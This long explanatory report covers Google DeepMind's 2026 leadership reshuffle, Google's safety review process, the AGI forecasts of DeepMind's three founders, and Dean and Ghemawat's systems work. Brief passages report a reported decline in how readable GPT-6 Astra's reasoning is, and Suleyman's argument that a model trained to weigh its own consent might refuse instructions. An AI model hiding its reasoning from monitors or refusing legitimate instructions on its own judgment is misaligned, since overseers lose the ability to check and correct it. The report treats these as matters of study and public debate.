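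According to two of Cai's sources, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff at the lab-wide meeting on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would leave the lab and join Google's corporate reporting structure. Cai did not name the teams, and Google declined to answer questions about the structural changes, so it is unclear whether the move affects people who work on policy or ethics. Their independence from Google's management would matter more than that of an events team, for example.

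At the same meeting, Hassabis gave a talk about how AI could advance science and alter society, according to three people with direct knowledge of it. As chair, he would focus on these subjects.

Authority had already begun to shift from London to California. Four of Cai's sources said that some of the lab's leaders lost influence after Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in 2025, while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction. One source with direct knowledge said that leaders in London in particular lost influence, because Hassabis was less involved and Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters. Employees told Nolan about months of rumours and a "background pressure" of work moving to Mountain View. One engineer said Google had also been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

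According to OODA Loop, the Financial Times called the result a fundamental reordering of the company's AI leadership. Olson, by then writing for Bloomberg, wrote that people close to the lab suspected a falling-out at the top in which Kavukcuoglu had outmanoeuvred Hassabis. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* relays her account as informed speculation.

A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was moving to Mountain View and said the company remained committed to London. That may be true, but it mainly concerns where people work. London could keep all its researchers and still have less influence over what they work on, because Kavukcuoglu and Pichai are both in California.

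### Sergey Brin's role

Google co-founder Sergey Brin no longer holds an executive title. He began working at the office several days a week in 2023, according to a summary of Fortune's *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, and told employees in a February 2025 memo that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. Hassabis welcomed his return at the time, saying it had "been fantastic" to see and had helped secure resources for training large models.

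In April 2026, as Anthropic was previewing Claude Mythos, Brin urged hundreds of employees at a town hall to help Google DeepMind move faster. Cai's account comes from one person familiar with Brin's remarks. That person and another said Brin had urged key AI staff in recent months to go all in on Gemini.

Cai also relied on a single source for each of two important claims. One was that Brin had used his implicit power as a co-founder to direct resources to particular areas, such as recursive self-improvement. The other was that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google declined to make Brin available for an interview or to answer questions about his recent involvement.

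Other reports make it plausible that Brin has a large informal role. The Financial Times reported that Kavukcuoglu leads Gemini's development from a desk beside Brin's, and an engineer quoted by Nolan described Brin as "incredibly hands-on". But neither Cai nor Nolan reported that Brin had asked for Hassabis to go. Pichai announced the change and chose the reporting lines. Brin's influence is harder to trace because he has no formal post at the lab and so does not appear in Google's descriptions of who runs it.

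### A check on Google or a cause of delay

Some employees valued the lab's separateness because it gave them an identity and restrained Google. After the founders of Discovery Loop left, some feared that the lab would lose more of its protection from commercial pressure. Hassabis had provided some of that protection by resisting projects that might have earned Alphabet money, Reuters reported in 2025. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

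DeepMind's independence did much less to limit military work, since Google signed the Pentagon agreement while Hassabis was still CEO. The reshuffle may therefore take away some of researchers' freedom to pursue long-term projects, but DeepMind already lacked an effective veto over how Google uses its models.

The argument for tighter control is that Google was losing time. Nolan suggested that its headquarters might have lost patience with late models. Kavukcuoglu can now settle disagreements among Gemini's project leaders himself. He was also better placed than Hassabis to work with the rest of the company. Even before he moved to California, he was the lab's main contact with Google Cloud, according to a source with direct knowledge. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that he had handled Google's complicated internal politics successfully.

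This argument is stronger for decisions inside the lab, such as how to divide computing power between coding and other work, than for delays caused by bureaucracy elsewhere in Google. Moving the lab closer to the parent company removes one layer of management, but could give the product groups more say over each model. Google released models much faster that autumn, though Kavukcuoglu himself credited investment decisions from the spring.

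### Who answers for safety and releases

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis told staff in the August memos who would be responsible for the safety of Google's models. Pichai listed what Kavukcuoglu would oversee, but did not mention safety reviews or the approval of releases.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) had described the company's review procedure six months earlier. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, and other reviews cover the applications that Google builds with them. The company also has an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, but it only makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. A body inside the lab that Kavukcuoglu now runs therefore had formal authority to approve new models.

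For the most severe risks, the lab follows Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, published on 17 April, was the newest of the four versions on its website that summer. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the lab tests how close the model comes to "Critical Capability Levels". These are thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. If a model reaches one, the lab adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk using a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before a broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

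The framework leaves the lab a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it may accept a risk more readily if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. Its "appropriate governance function" can waive the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called its governance section "thin" and noted that outsiders had little means of holding the lab to account.

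The framework also has thresholds for models that can speed up AI research, the ability that recursive self-improvement depends on. If a model reaches one, the lab must reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing the model or using it internally in a high-risk way. The lab can keep developing the model before doing so, but must protect it against theft and tampering. It could therefore continue much of the work that Brin reportedly favoured without first passing that part of the review.

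Kavukcuoglu must deliver new models quickly and has the final say on the lab's major decisions, presumably including whether a model is safe enough to release. Hassabis faced the same conflict as CEO, but he had argued publicly for more time to deal with AI's risks. Google's spokespeople did not tell Cai or Nolan whether Kavukcuoglu can overrule the Launch Review forum, or whether Hassabis, as chair, has any formal role in its decisions.

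The August memos also did not mention the 2014 Ethics Board. Its status matters more now that Hassabis believes AGI is near. If the original agreement still applies, he may sit on a board with legal control of the technology, which would give him much more power than his new positions suggest. If it has lapsed, he can only advise the people who will decide what Google does with AGI.

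## Where DeepMind's three founders stand in 2026

Of DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis advises Google on AGI and runs Isomorphic Labs, Shane Legg studies AGI at Google DeepMind, and Mustafa Suleyman builds models for Microsoft. All three expect AI to match people at much intellectual work within a few years, but they disagree about what would count as AGI and how people should control it.

### What each man brought in 2010

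The three started DeepMind in London in September 2010. According to the website Neuron Makers, serious people did not put "general intelligence" in a business plan at the time. Hassabis had co-designed the computer game Theme Park as a teenager, run his own games company and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he studied memory and imagination. He thought knowledge of the brain could help researchers build a general AI.

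Legg, a New Zealander, brought a theory of what such an AI would be. According to OneCerebral's *Can we achieve AGI by 2028?*, he wrote his doctoral thesis on machine intelligence at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland, and it won a research prize. He then worked at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit and got to know Hassabis.

Suleyman, who was not a scientist, had left Oxford without a degree, helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy and conflict resolution. He knew Hassabis through Hassabis's younger brother. At DeepMind he led the work of applying its research, including the health division that Google absorbed in 2018.

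### Legg's definition of intelligence and his forecast

Legg helped name the field. In a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, he said that the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to write a book about machines that could do many different things, unlike the specialised programs of the day. Legg suggested calling the subject "artificial general intelligence". He and Goertzel learned years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security.

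Legg and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, also proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote the score of an agent *π* as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*μ*, *π*)

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. A program that plays only chess scores badly, however well it plays, because it fails in almost every other environment. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, DQN, was a small practical step towards the same idea.

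Legg now uses a more practical definition. He calls an AI "minimal AGI" if it can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do, and "full AGI" if it can also match exceptional people, such as those who invent new theories in physics or compose great symphonies. He described a two-stage test for minimal AGI on the Google DeepMind podcast. Researchers would first give the AI thousands of tasks for which they knew typical human performance, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would spend a month or more looking for any ordinary mental task it could not do, with permission to examine its inner workings. The AI would qualify if they found none.

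The models of December 2025 fell short of that standard. Legg said they could use far more languages than any person but were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as someone does in a new job. They also had trouble reasoning about pictures, such as recognising that a car looks small only because it is far away.

Legg's AGI forecast has hardly changed since 2009, when he named 2028, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. In September 2026 he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then; 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reported this from a Financial Times interview. He made the forecast before DeepMind existed, so he did not adopt it to suit Google.

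Legg kept his title in the August reshuffle, but for the first time since 2010 he works in a lab that none of the founders runs. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, still described him as the lab's Chief AGI Scientist in mid-September, and he had also become a director and the managing editor of the new institute. OneCerebral's profile, written for an earlier interview, also describes him as leading the lab's technical AGI safety team.

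### Suleyman's route to Microsoft

Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019 and moved to Google that December as a vice president working on AI products and policy. In January 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints that he bullied staff. It also reported that he had lost most of his management duties before his leave. Suleyman apologised and acknowledged that he had driven people too hard.

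Suleyman left Google in early 2022 and founded Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, like Discovery Loop. Inflection released Pi, a chatbot meant to be a supportive companion, and raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and others.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Suleyman became CEO of Microsoft AI, a new division responsible for consumer products including the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser.

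Suleyman's job has since moved from products to research. In November 2025 he set up a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In March 2026 Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot for both consumers and businesses, which left Suleyman to concentrate on Microsoft's own models. Five months later Hassabis made nearly the opposite change, giving up responsibility for models while continuing to work on long-term questions.

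| | Hassabis | Legg | Suleyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Post in late 2026** | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet; CEO of Isomorphic Labs | Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind; managing editor of the DeepMind Institute | CEO of Microsoft AI, concentrating on its models |
| **Latest forecast** | AGI in two to three years (October) | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 (September) | AI better than people at many, if not most, digital office tasks by 2028 (December) |
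| **Control** | An American body to test models, able to coordinate a slowdown | Safety must keep up with ability; slower releases are worth considering | Containment, and no training that encourages a model to think it has feelings |
| **Working inside a large company** | Sold DeepMind to Google, sought independence, stayed | Sold DeepMind to Google, sought independence, stayed | Left Google for his own start-up, then joined Microsoft |

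### When AGI arrives

The three men are forecasting different things, although their dates in the table look close together. Legg's minimal AGI would match a typical person. Hassabis's standard, which includes originality like Einstein's, is much closer to Legg's full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean the early 2030s. Hassabis's October forecast points to 2028 or 2029. On comparable definitions, Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg by at least a year.

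This change is recent. In June Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind Chief Says AGI Could Arrive Around 2030 and Urges Rapid Preparation*. He called 2026 a turning point because AI agents had become useful. Legg gave his estimate for full AGI in December 2025, before most of that progress, and may have shortened it since. In September he repeated only his forecast for minimal AGI.

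Suleyman changed his forecast of AI's effect on office work twice in 2026. In February he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks done "sitting down at a computer" within 12 to 18 months, and named accounting, law, marketing and project management. In June, Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, reported him as saying that AI would automate dull tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in that time. His December forecast fell between the two. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, quotes him as saying that models would outdo people at "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028.

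Suleyman probably measures AI by office tasks partly because Microsoft sells software to offices. Legg rejects economic tests altogether. When he was asked about a proposal to call an AI general if it could turn a small sum into a million dollars, he replied that a trading algorithm might be able to do that and nothing else.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the age of AGI had begun. Legg disagreed, and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires an AI to do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg's stricter standard also suits Google, which had not yet released Gemini 4 and so had an interest in denying that a rival had reached AGI first. But the disagreement is one of substance, because Legg had insisted on generality since his work with Hutter and had described his test nine months before the argument with Brockman.

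Legg and Suleyman also emphasise different causes of progress. Suleyman pointed to computing power, and told Fortune's conference in December that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". Legg thinks fixing some of the remaining weaknesses will require new designs. To learn continually, for example, an AI might store new experiences in a separate memory and gradually train them into the underlying model.

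### How people should control it

Hassabis proposed his American testing body in July because he thought an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" was advancing AI's capabilities faster than people could understand them. He hopes other countries will later agree on shared standards.

Legg agrees about the danger. He told the Financial Times that AI was advancing very fast and that its abilities must not get ahead of safety measures. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow the release of frontier models without pausing research. Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but said people still had to work out how to do it. Six weeks earlier, Pichai had told Google's staff to accelerate, so Legg was not simply repeating company policy.

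He calls his technical proposal System 2 safety, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). An AI facing an ethical decision would reason through it step by step, in a form that people could read. The method depends on the written reasoning accurately showing how the AI reached its decision.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan made a related argument in one of the first essays Legg published at the DeepMind Institute. According to 凤凰网, they found a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and thought regulation might help because competition gives companies less reason to keep reasoning readable. Under Hassabis's July plan, the new body would also check that models produce readable reasoning. The two founders who stayed at Google therefore differ mainly in emphasis, with Hassabis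 concentrating on institutions and Legg on the models themselves.

Suleyman starts instead from the worry that people will treat AI systems as conscious. In an August 2025 essay, he warned against building AI that only seems to be conscious, because people would then campaign for its rights. In September 2026, he directed his criticism mainly at Anthropic. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that the company's way of training its model could make AI impossible to control. The same week, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (Euronews, 2026) covered his warning that AI could create a competitor to humanity.

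Anthropic has a team that studies whether models could have welfare, and it has let some versions of Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users. The document it uses to train Claude also discusses whether the model might deserve compensation and whether its role might require its consent. Suleyman argues that a model that first considers how it feels about a situation would be "much, much more difficult" to control.

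Suleyman told Lichtenberg's colleague Jeremy Kahn that only something with a biological pain network can suffer, so a model deserves no moral protection however capable it becomes. Kahn raised research showing that models can form internal patterns that work somewhat like pain. Suleyman dismissed it because the patterns have no counterpart in biology. He was assuming the point in dispute, since people who take AI welfare seriously doubt that suffering requires a living body.

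His argument about control does not depend on whether models feel anything, because a model trained to consider its own consent might refuse an instruction either way. But if models could suffer, their suffering would matter even if it made them harder to control.

This disagreement is unlikely to come from Microsoft's commercial interests. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to customers, so Microsoft's head of AI had good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

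### Whether to build it inside a large company

All three founders once wanted to keep AGI out of the control of a single company, but DeepMind's talks with Google about autonomy failed in 2021. Each founder now works for one of the two companies best able to pay for AGI. What they have done since 2021 is the main evidence of their present views on whether a single company should control it.

Hassabis once put his hopes in who owned the laboratory, but now puts them in the rules that govern it. His proposed testing body would not change Google's ownership of DeepMind. He wrote in July that technologists could not and should not settle the economic and philosophical questions by themselves. Legg has taken a similar position through the institute, which invites outside researchers to contribute. He told Curi that science is international and that a breakthrough in China, Japan or the United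 States advances the whole field. Neither man has proposed taking AGI research out of Google.

Suleyman gave up running an independent company after two years at Inflection. It had raised more money than most start-ups, but its competitors could spend far more on computing. In December 2026 he said that Microsoft was two or three months behind the frontier "deliberately", because being at the very front is so expensive. This reflects Microsoft's position more than a principle about safety. Microsoft can sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while its own catch up. Google does not have that option in the same way, because it wants Gemini to lead. An outsider also cannot easily tell whether a company is three months behind by choice or because it has failed to close the gap.

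Suleyman has more direct power than his former partners because he can decide what Microsoft trains, unless Nadella overrules him. Hassabis and Legg can only publish an essay calling for caution or advise Kavukcuoglu to hold back a model.

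## What Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat built at Google

Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat joined Google within months of each other in 1999 and spent much of the next 27 years making thousands of cheap computers work together reliably. They started with web search. Dean later applied the same approach to neural networks, which led to Google Brain and eventually to Gemini.

Dean and Ghemawat both came to Google from Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, where they worked in different research laboratories. Dean had a doctorate from the University of Washington and Ghemawat had one from MIT. Dean told graduates in June 2026 that he "got the itch to join a startup in 1999", according to GeekWire. Google then had about 20 people and worked from an office above a shop in Palo Alto.

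Dean and Ghemawat often programmed together at one computer, as James Somers described in The New Yorker in 2018. Dean went on to run large research teams, while Ghemawat remained an engineer. They shared much of the credit for their work with each other and with colleagues.

| System and year of main paper | Dean | Ghemawat | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google File System, 2003 | Not an author | Helped lead the team | Howard Gobioff, Shun-Tak Leung |
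| MapReduce, 2004 | Co-author | Co-author | – |
| Bigtable, 2006 | Led the team with Ghemawat | Led the team with Dean | Fay Chang (first author) and six more |
| Spanner, 2012 | Co-author | Co-author | James Corbett (first author) and 23 more |
| DistBelief, 2012 | First author | Not an author | Andrew Ng, Quoc Le and others |
| TensorFlow, 2015 | One of the main designers | Co-author | Martín Abadi (first author) and the Google Brain team |
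| TPU, 2017 | Argued for custom chips; co-author | Not an author | Norman Jouppi (first author) and Google's hardware team |
| Pathways, 2022 | One of the original designers | Co-author | Paul Barham (first author) and others |
| Gemini, 2023 | Co-lead | Not a co-lead | Oriol Vinyals, Noam Shazeer and many others |

### The search index

A search engine answers a query by looking up its words in an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. Somers wrote that in March 2000 Google's index was five months out of date because the software that built it kept failing. Dean and Ghemawat traced part of the problem to faulty memory chips that were changing the data. Google used cheap machines, so its software had to handle such faults.

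The web and the number of searches were growing faster than Google could install computers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2013) wrote that Dean and Ghemawat looked for software solutions to what had seemed a hardware problem. Dean says on his Google profile page, *Jeffrey Dean*, that he worked on five generations of the systems that collect pages, index them and answer queries. He also improved how Google ranked pages by using the text of links that pointed to them, and was one of three people who built its first system for serving advertisements.

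### The Google File System

Google also needed somewhere to store the pages. *The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) described GFS, a storage system for clusters so large that some of their parts were always broken. GFS splits each file into 64-megabyte chunks and normally keeps three copies of each on different machines. If one machine fails, programs can use another copy while GFS replaces the lost one.

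A single computer, the master, records which chunks make up each file and where their copies are. A program that wants to read a file gets the location from the master, then fetches the data directly from a machine that holds it, so the master handles very little data. The master needs less than 64 bytes of memory per chunk, so about one gigabyte is enough to keep track of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of full chunks.

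Writing is harder, because two programs may try to change the same chunk at once. If the machines holding the copies applied the changes in different orders, the copies would no longer match. According to MIT's *6.5840 2026 Lecture 3* (2026), notes for a course that still teaches GFS, the master prevents this by making one of the machines the "primary", which sets the order for the others. The appointment lasts 60 seconds unless the master renews it. If the master loses contact with the primary, it waits for the appointment to expire before choosing another, so that there are never two primaries at once.

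GFS sacrificed some consistency for speed and simplicity. A failed write could leave copies of the data different from each other, and retrying a write could create duplicate records, which other programs had to filter out. Google's engineers later found this more painful than they had expected. The single master also became a bottleneck, because the number of files grew to 1,000 times the figure in the 2003 paper. Google replaced GFS with Colossus, which apparently divides the master's work among many machines, according to MIT.

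### MapReduce

GFS stored the web, but Google's engineers also had to process it. Counting the links to every page is simple, but when the pages are on thousands of machines, most of the program deals with dividing up the work, moving data and recovering from failures. Dean and Ghemawat built a shared library that handles all three tasks, which they described in *MapReduce* (2004). A programmer using it writes only two short functions, "map" and "reduce".

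Counting words is the standard example. Suppose that three documents read "the cat sat", "the dog sat" and "the cat ran".

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Each document goes to a different machine, which outputs every word with the number 1 | Document 1: (the, 1), (cat, 1), (sat, 1); document 2: (the, 1), (dog, 1), (sat, 1); document 3: (the, 1), (cat, 1), (ran, 1) |
| Shuffle | The library brings together all the numbers for the same word | cat: 1, 1; dog: 1; ran: 1; sat: 1, 1; the: 1, 1, 1 |
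| Reduce | Each machine adds up the numbers for the words it received | cat: 2; dog: 1; ran: 1; sat: 2; the: 3 |

In the shuffle, every machine uses the same formula to work out from a word which machine should receive it, so both copies of "cat" reach the same machine even though they started on different ones. A small change makes the program build a search index instead of counting words. Map outputs each word with its document's number instead of 1, and reduce sorts the numbers for each word into a list. The list for "cat" is documents 1 and 3.

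A master computer assigns tasks to the other machines and regularly checks that they are responding. If one stops responding, the master gives its work to another machine. A slow machine can also delay the whole job, which is not finished until its last task is. In one case, a bug disabled the processors' caches and made the affected machines more than 100 times slower. To limit such delays, the master starts a second copy of each unfinished task near the end of a job and uses whichever copy finishes first.

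Dean and Ghemawat tested these safeguards by sorting about a terabyte of data on roughly 1,700 machines, which normally took 891 seconds. When they killed 200 of the 1,746 worker processes, the job took only 5% longer. When they switched off the second copies of slow tasks, it took 44% longer, so slow machines could delay a job more than broken ones.

Google used MapReduce to rewrite the software that built its search index from more than 20 terabytes of documents. One part of the software shrank from about 3,800 lines of code to 700, and a change that had taken a few months in the old system took a few days in the new one. Dean and Ghemawat reported 29,423 MapReduce jobs in August 2004. Google later ran an average of 100,000 a day, according to a follow-up article's abstract, which is reproduced in High Scalability's *Paper*.

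Dean and Ghemawat took the idea of map and reduce from older programming languages such as Lisp, and other researchers had already built systems that ran programs in parallel automatically. Their contribution was a version that kept working on thousands of unreliable machines. Because Google published the design, outsiders could copy it in Hadoop, a free program that many companies adopted. In 2007 Dean and colleagues built some of Google's early language models, which were used for translation. The models had 300 billion parameters, which recorded how often short sequences of words appeared in trillions of words of text.

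### Bigtable and Spanner

MapReduce worked well for processing an entire collection of data, but many products need to find or change a single record quickly. GFS was inefficient for large numbers of small files. *Bigtable* (Chang, Dean and colleagues, 2006) described a database that could spread petabytes of data over thousands of servers. Google was using it for web indexing, Google Earth and Google Finance.

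Bigtable stores each value under a row, a column and a time. For example, Google could store a web page's contents in a row named after the page's address, in a column for contents, under the date it collected the page, so older versions remain available. Bigtable keeps the rows in alphabetical order, divides them into ranges and moves the ranges between servers as the load changes. By 2023 it was handling more than 6 billion requests a second at peak times, according to Dean.

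Bigtable guaranteed that a change to one row would either finish or have no effect, but it didn't guarantee this for a change to several rows. A bank transfer needs that guarantee across rows, because it must take money from one account and add it to another, or do neither. Iqbal also notes in *Spanner*, a set of university lecture slides, that copies of Bigtable data could disagree for a while, and that Megastore, a system Google built on top of Bigtable, was slow at writing data.

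Google built Spanner to solve this problem. Corbett, Dean and colleagues described it in *Spanner* as the first system to spread data around the world and still keep such transactions consistent. It keeps copies in several data centres and uses a voting method called Paxos to make them agree. If one data centre fails, programs switch to a copy elsewhere.

Spanner puts transactions in order by giving each one a time. Clocks on different machines never agree exactly, so a later transaction could otherwise get an earlier time. Google installed GPS receivers and atomic clocks in its data centres, which let each machine calculate the greatest possible error in its own clock. After giving a transaction a time, Spanner waits, usually for a few milliseconds, until that time must have passed on every clock before it shows the result. Any transaction that starts afterwards gets a later time, even on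 another continent.

ACM gave Dean and Ghemawat a joint $175,000 award for their work on these and earlier systems. The citation, quoted in UW CSE's *Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat win ACM* (2013), credited their efforts "along with those of their collaborators". The mention of collaborators matters most for Spanner, whose main paper has 26 authors.

### DistBelief and TensorFlow

In 1990, Dean had written an undergraduate thesis on training neural networks in parallel, but computers were then too slow for most uses of such networks. He returned to the subject in 2011, when he co-founded Google Brain. MapReduce was poorly suited to this work because a neural network learns by adjusting the same set of numbers, its parameters, over and over, while MapReduce was designed to pass through data in separate steps.

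Dean and his colleagues built DistBelief instead. It runs several copies of a network, each learning from a different part of the data. Every copy sends its corrections to a shared set of servers and collects the latest parameters without waiting for the others. The copies often work with slightly outdated parameters, but the researchers found that the network still learned well. They used DistBelief to train models with 2 billion parameters, when the largest in published research had 10 million to 50 million, according to Dean.

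In the best-known experiment, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on unlabeled still images from YouTube videos. One of its artificial neurons learned to respond to cats. Google used DistBelief for hundreds of other projects, including speech recognition.

DistBelief was hard to adapt to new kinds of network, so Google Brain replaced it with TensorFlow. A researcher describes a model as a graph of mathematical operations, and TensorFlow assigns the operations to whatever processors are available, so the same model can run on a phone or across a data centre. Dean was one of the main designers, and he persuaded Google to give the software away in 2015. Millions of people have since used it. Google's own researchers later moved much of their work to JAX, a newer library that others at the company developed.

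### The TPU

As Google's neural networks improved, the company worried about the cost of running them. Norman Jouppi and colleagues wrote in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that the concern became urgent in 2013. Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its new speech recognition networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. Meeting that demand with ordinary processors would have been very expensive.

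Dean had recognised early that neural networks would need their own chips. A hardware team led by Jouppi designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, so the chip has 65,536 small multipliers in a 256-by-256 square. Data moves through the square from one multiplier to the next, which saves the energy of repeatedly fetching it from memory. The multipliers use 8-bit whole numbers, which are less precise than the numbers used in training but precise enough to run a finished model.

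Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip from the same period, on six programs that represented 95% of Google's demand for running neural networks. The TPU was about 15 to 30 times faster on average. It did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt, which reduces electricity and cooling costs. These figures apply only to Google's programs and the chips of around 2015. The first TPU could not train models, but later versions could, and Google now uses them to train Gemini.

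### Pathways and Gemini

By the end of the 2010s, Google was training models on so many chips that coordinating them had become difficult. Under the usual method, every machine ran the same program in step with the others. This worked well for a uniform model on identical chips, but made it awkward to have different parts of a model do different work.

Dean was one of the original designers of Pathways, which lets a single program control thousands of chips. The controller sends out instructions before earlier results are ready, so the chips do not have to wait for it. In tests on 2,048 TPUs, Pathways kept the chips almost as fully busy as the older method did and allowed more varied designs. Google then used it to train PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 TPUs.

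Dean also helped develop two techniques that reduce the computation that large models need. With Geoffrey Hinton and Vinyals he introduced distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate the outputs of a large one. In 2017 he, Shazeer, Le and others published a design that divides part of a network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each word, so the model can have far more parameters without much more computation per word. Google has used both techniques in Gemini models.

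Gemini brought together people who had worked on language models at Google Brain and DeepMind. Dean named it after the twins of the zodiac, partly to represent the two teams. Google trained the first version on TPUs, using Pathways and JAX. Gemini was much less Dean's own work than MapReduce, because hundreds of people built it and he shared its technical leadership with Vinyals and Shazeer.

### Dean as a manager

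Google Brain began as a small research project, but Google soon used its methods throughout the company. According to *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future* (Vanian, 2016), Google had created more than 1,000 deep learning projects by 2016, for products including YouTube, translation and photos.

Dean ran his laboratory with the same approach he had used to build shared systems for search, and he liked research that several teams could reuse. He told Vanian about a model that found shop names in street photographs for Google Maps. Another team used the same kind of model on satellite images to find roofs suitable for solar panels, and researchers then tried it on medical scans.

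In 2018 Google put Dean in charge of all its AI research outside DeepMind. When he became chief scientist after the 2023 merger, he gave up managing a large division and went back to technical work, mainly on Gemini. Ghemawat never took a comparable management post. He held the rank of Senior Fellow, which Google created for him and Dean.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure

Dean's management came under its most public criticism in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru left Google. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that large language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from the internet and could produce convincing text without understanding it. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names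 of Google employees.

Gebru said Google had not given her a fair chance to answer the objections. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed a group of colleagues to complain that the company's work on diversity was achieving nothing. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her.

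Dean told staff that Gebru had resigned. He wrote that internal reviewers needed two weeks but she had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline, and that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Google would not accept her conditions, so it was respecting her decision to leave. Another manager had told Gebru to leave immediately because her email to colleagues was inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

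The two sides disagreed mainly about what to call Gebru's departure, and less about what happened. Gebru had threatened to resign and offered to discuss a date, but Google chose one without further talks. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google Brain, also disputed Dean's account of the review. He said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their references to other research.

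More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised for the way the episode had made some staff doubt their place at the company, and promised a review. In February 2021 Google changed how it handled senior employees' departures but did not publish the review's findings. Dean acknowledged to staff that Google should have handled the matter more sensitively. The company dismissed Mitchell the same month, accusing her of moving confidential documents out of its systems. Samy Bengio, a senior Google Brain manager who had supported Gebru, left that spring.

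Dean continued to dispute an estimate that Gebru and her co-authors had cited in the paper for the carbon emissions from training a language model. In 2021 he co-wrote a study that found the estimate far too high, and he still describes the subject on his profile page as "rife with misinformation". Even if he was right, that would not settle whether Google had treated Gebru fairly.

### Who took over, and what Google still uses

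Kavukcuoglu oversees frontier research and the development of Gemini, the largest project Dean left behind in August 2026, and so has final responsibility for it. Google did not say in its August memos who would take over the technical work that Dean and Vinyals had done as co-leads, which included combining the work of many teams into one model.

Dean worked across Google DeepMind and Google Research, often on the details of their computing systems. Nobody named in the memos took over that work. The title of chief scientist has caused some confusion about who succeeded him. Search Engine Journal's *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away* reported that Hassabis had replaced Dean, but Hassabis's new post at Alphabet focuses mainly on AGI.

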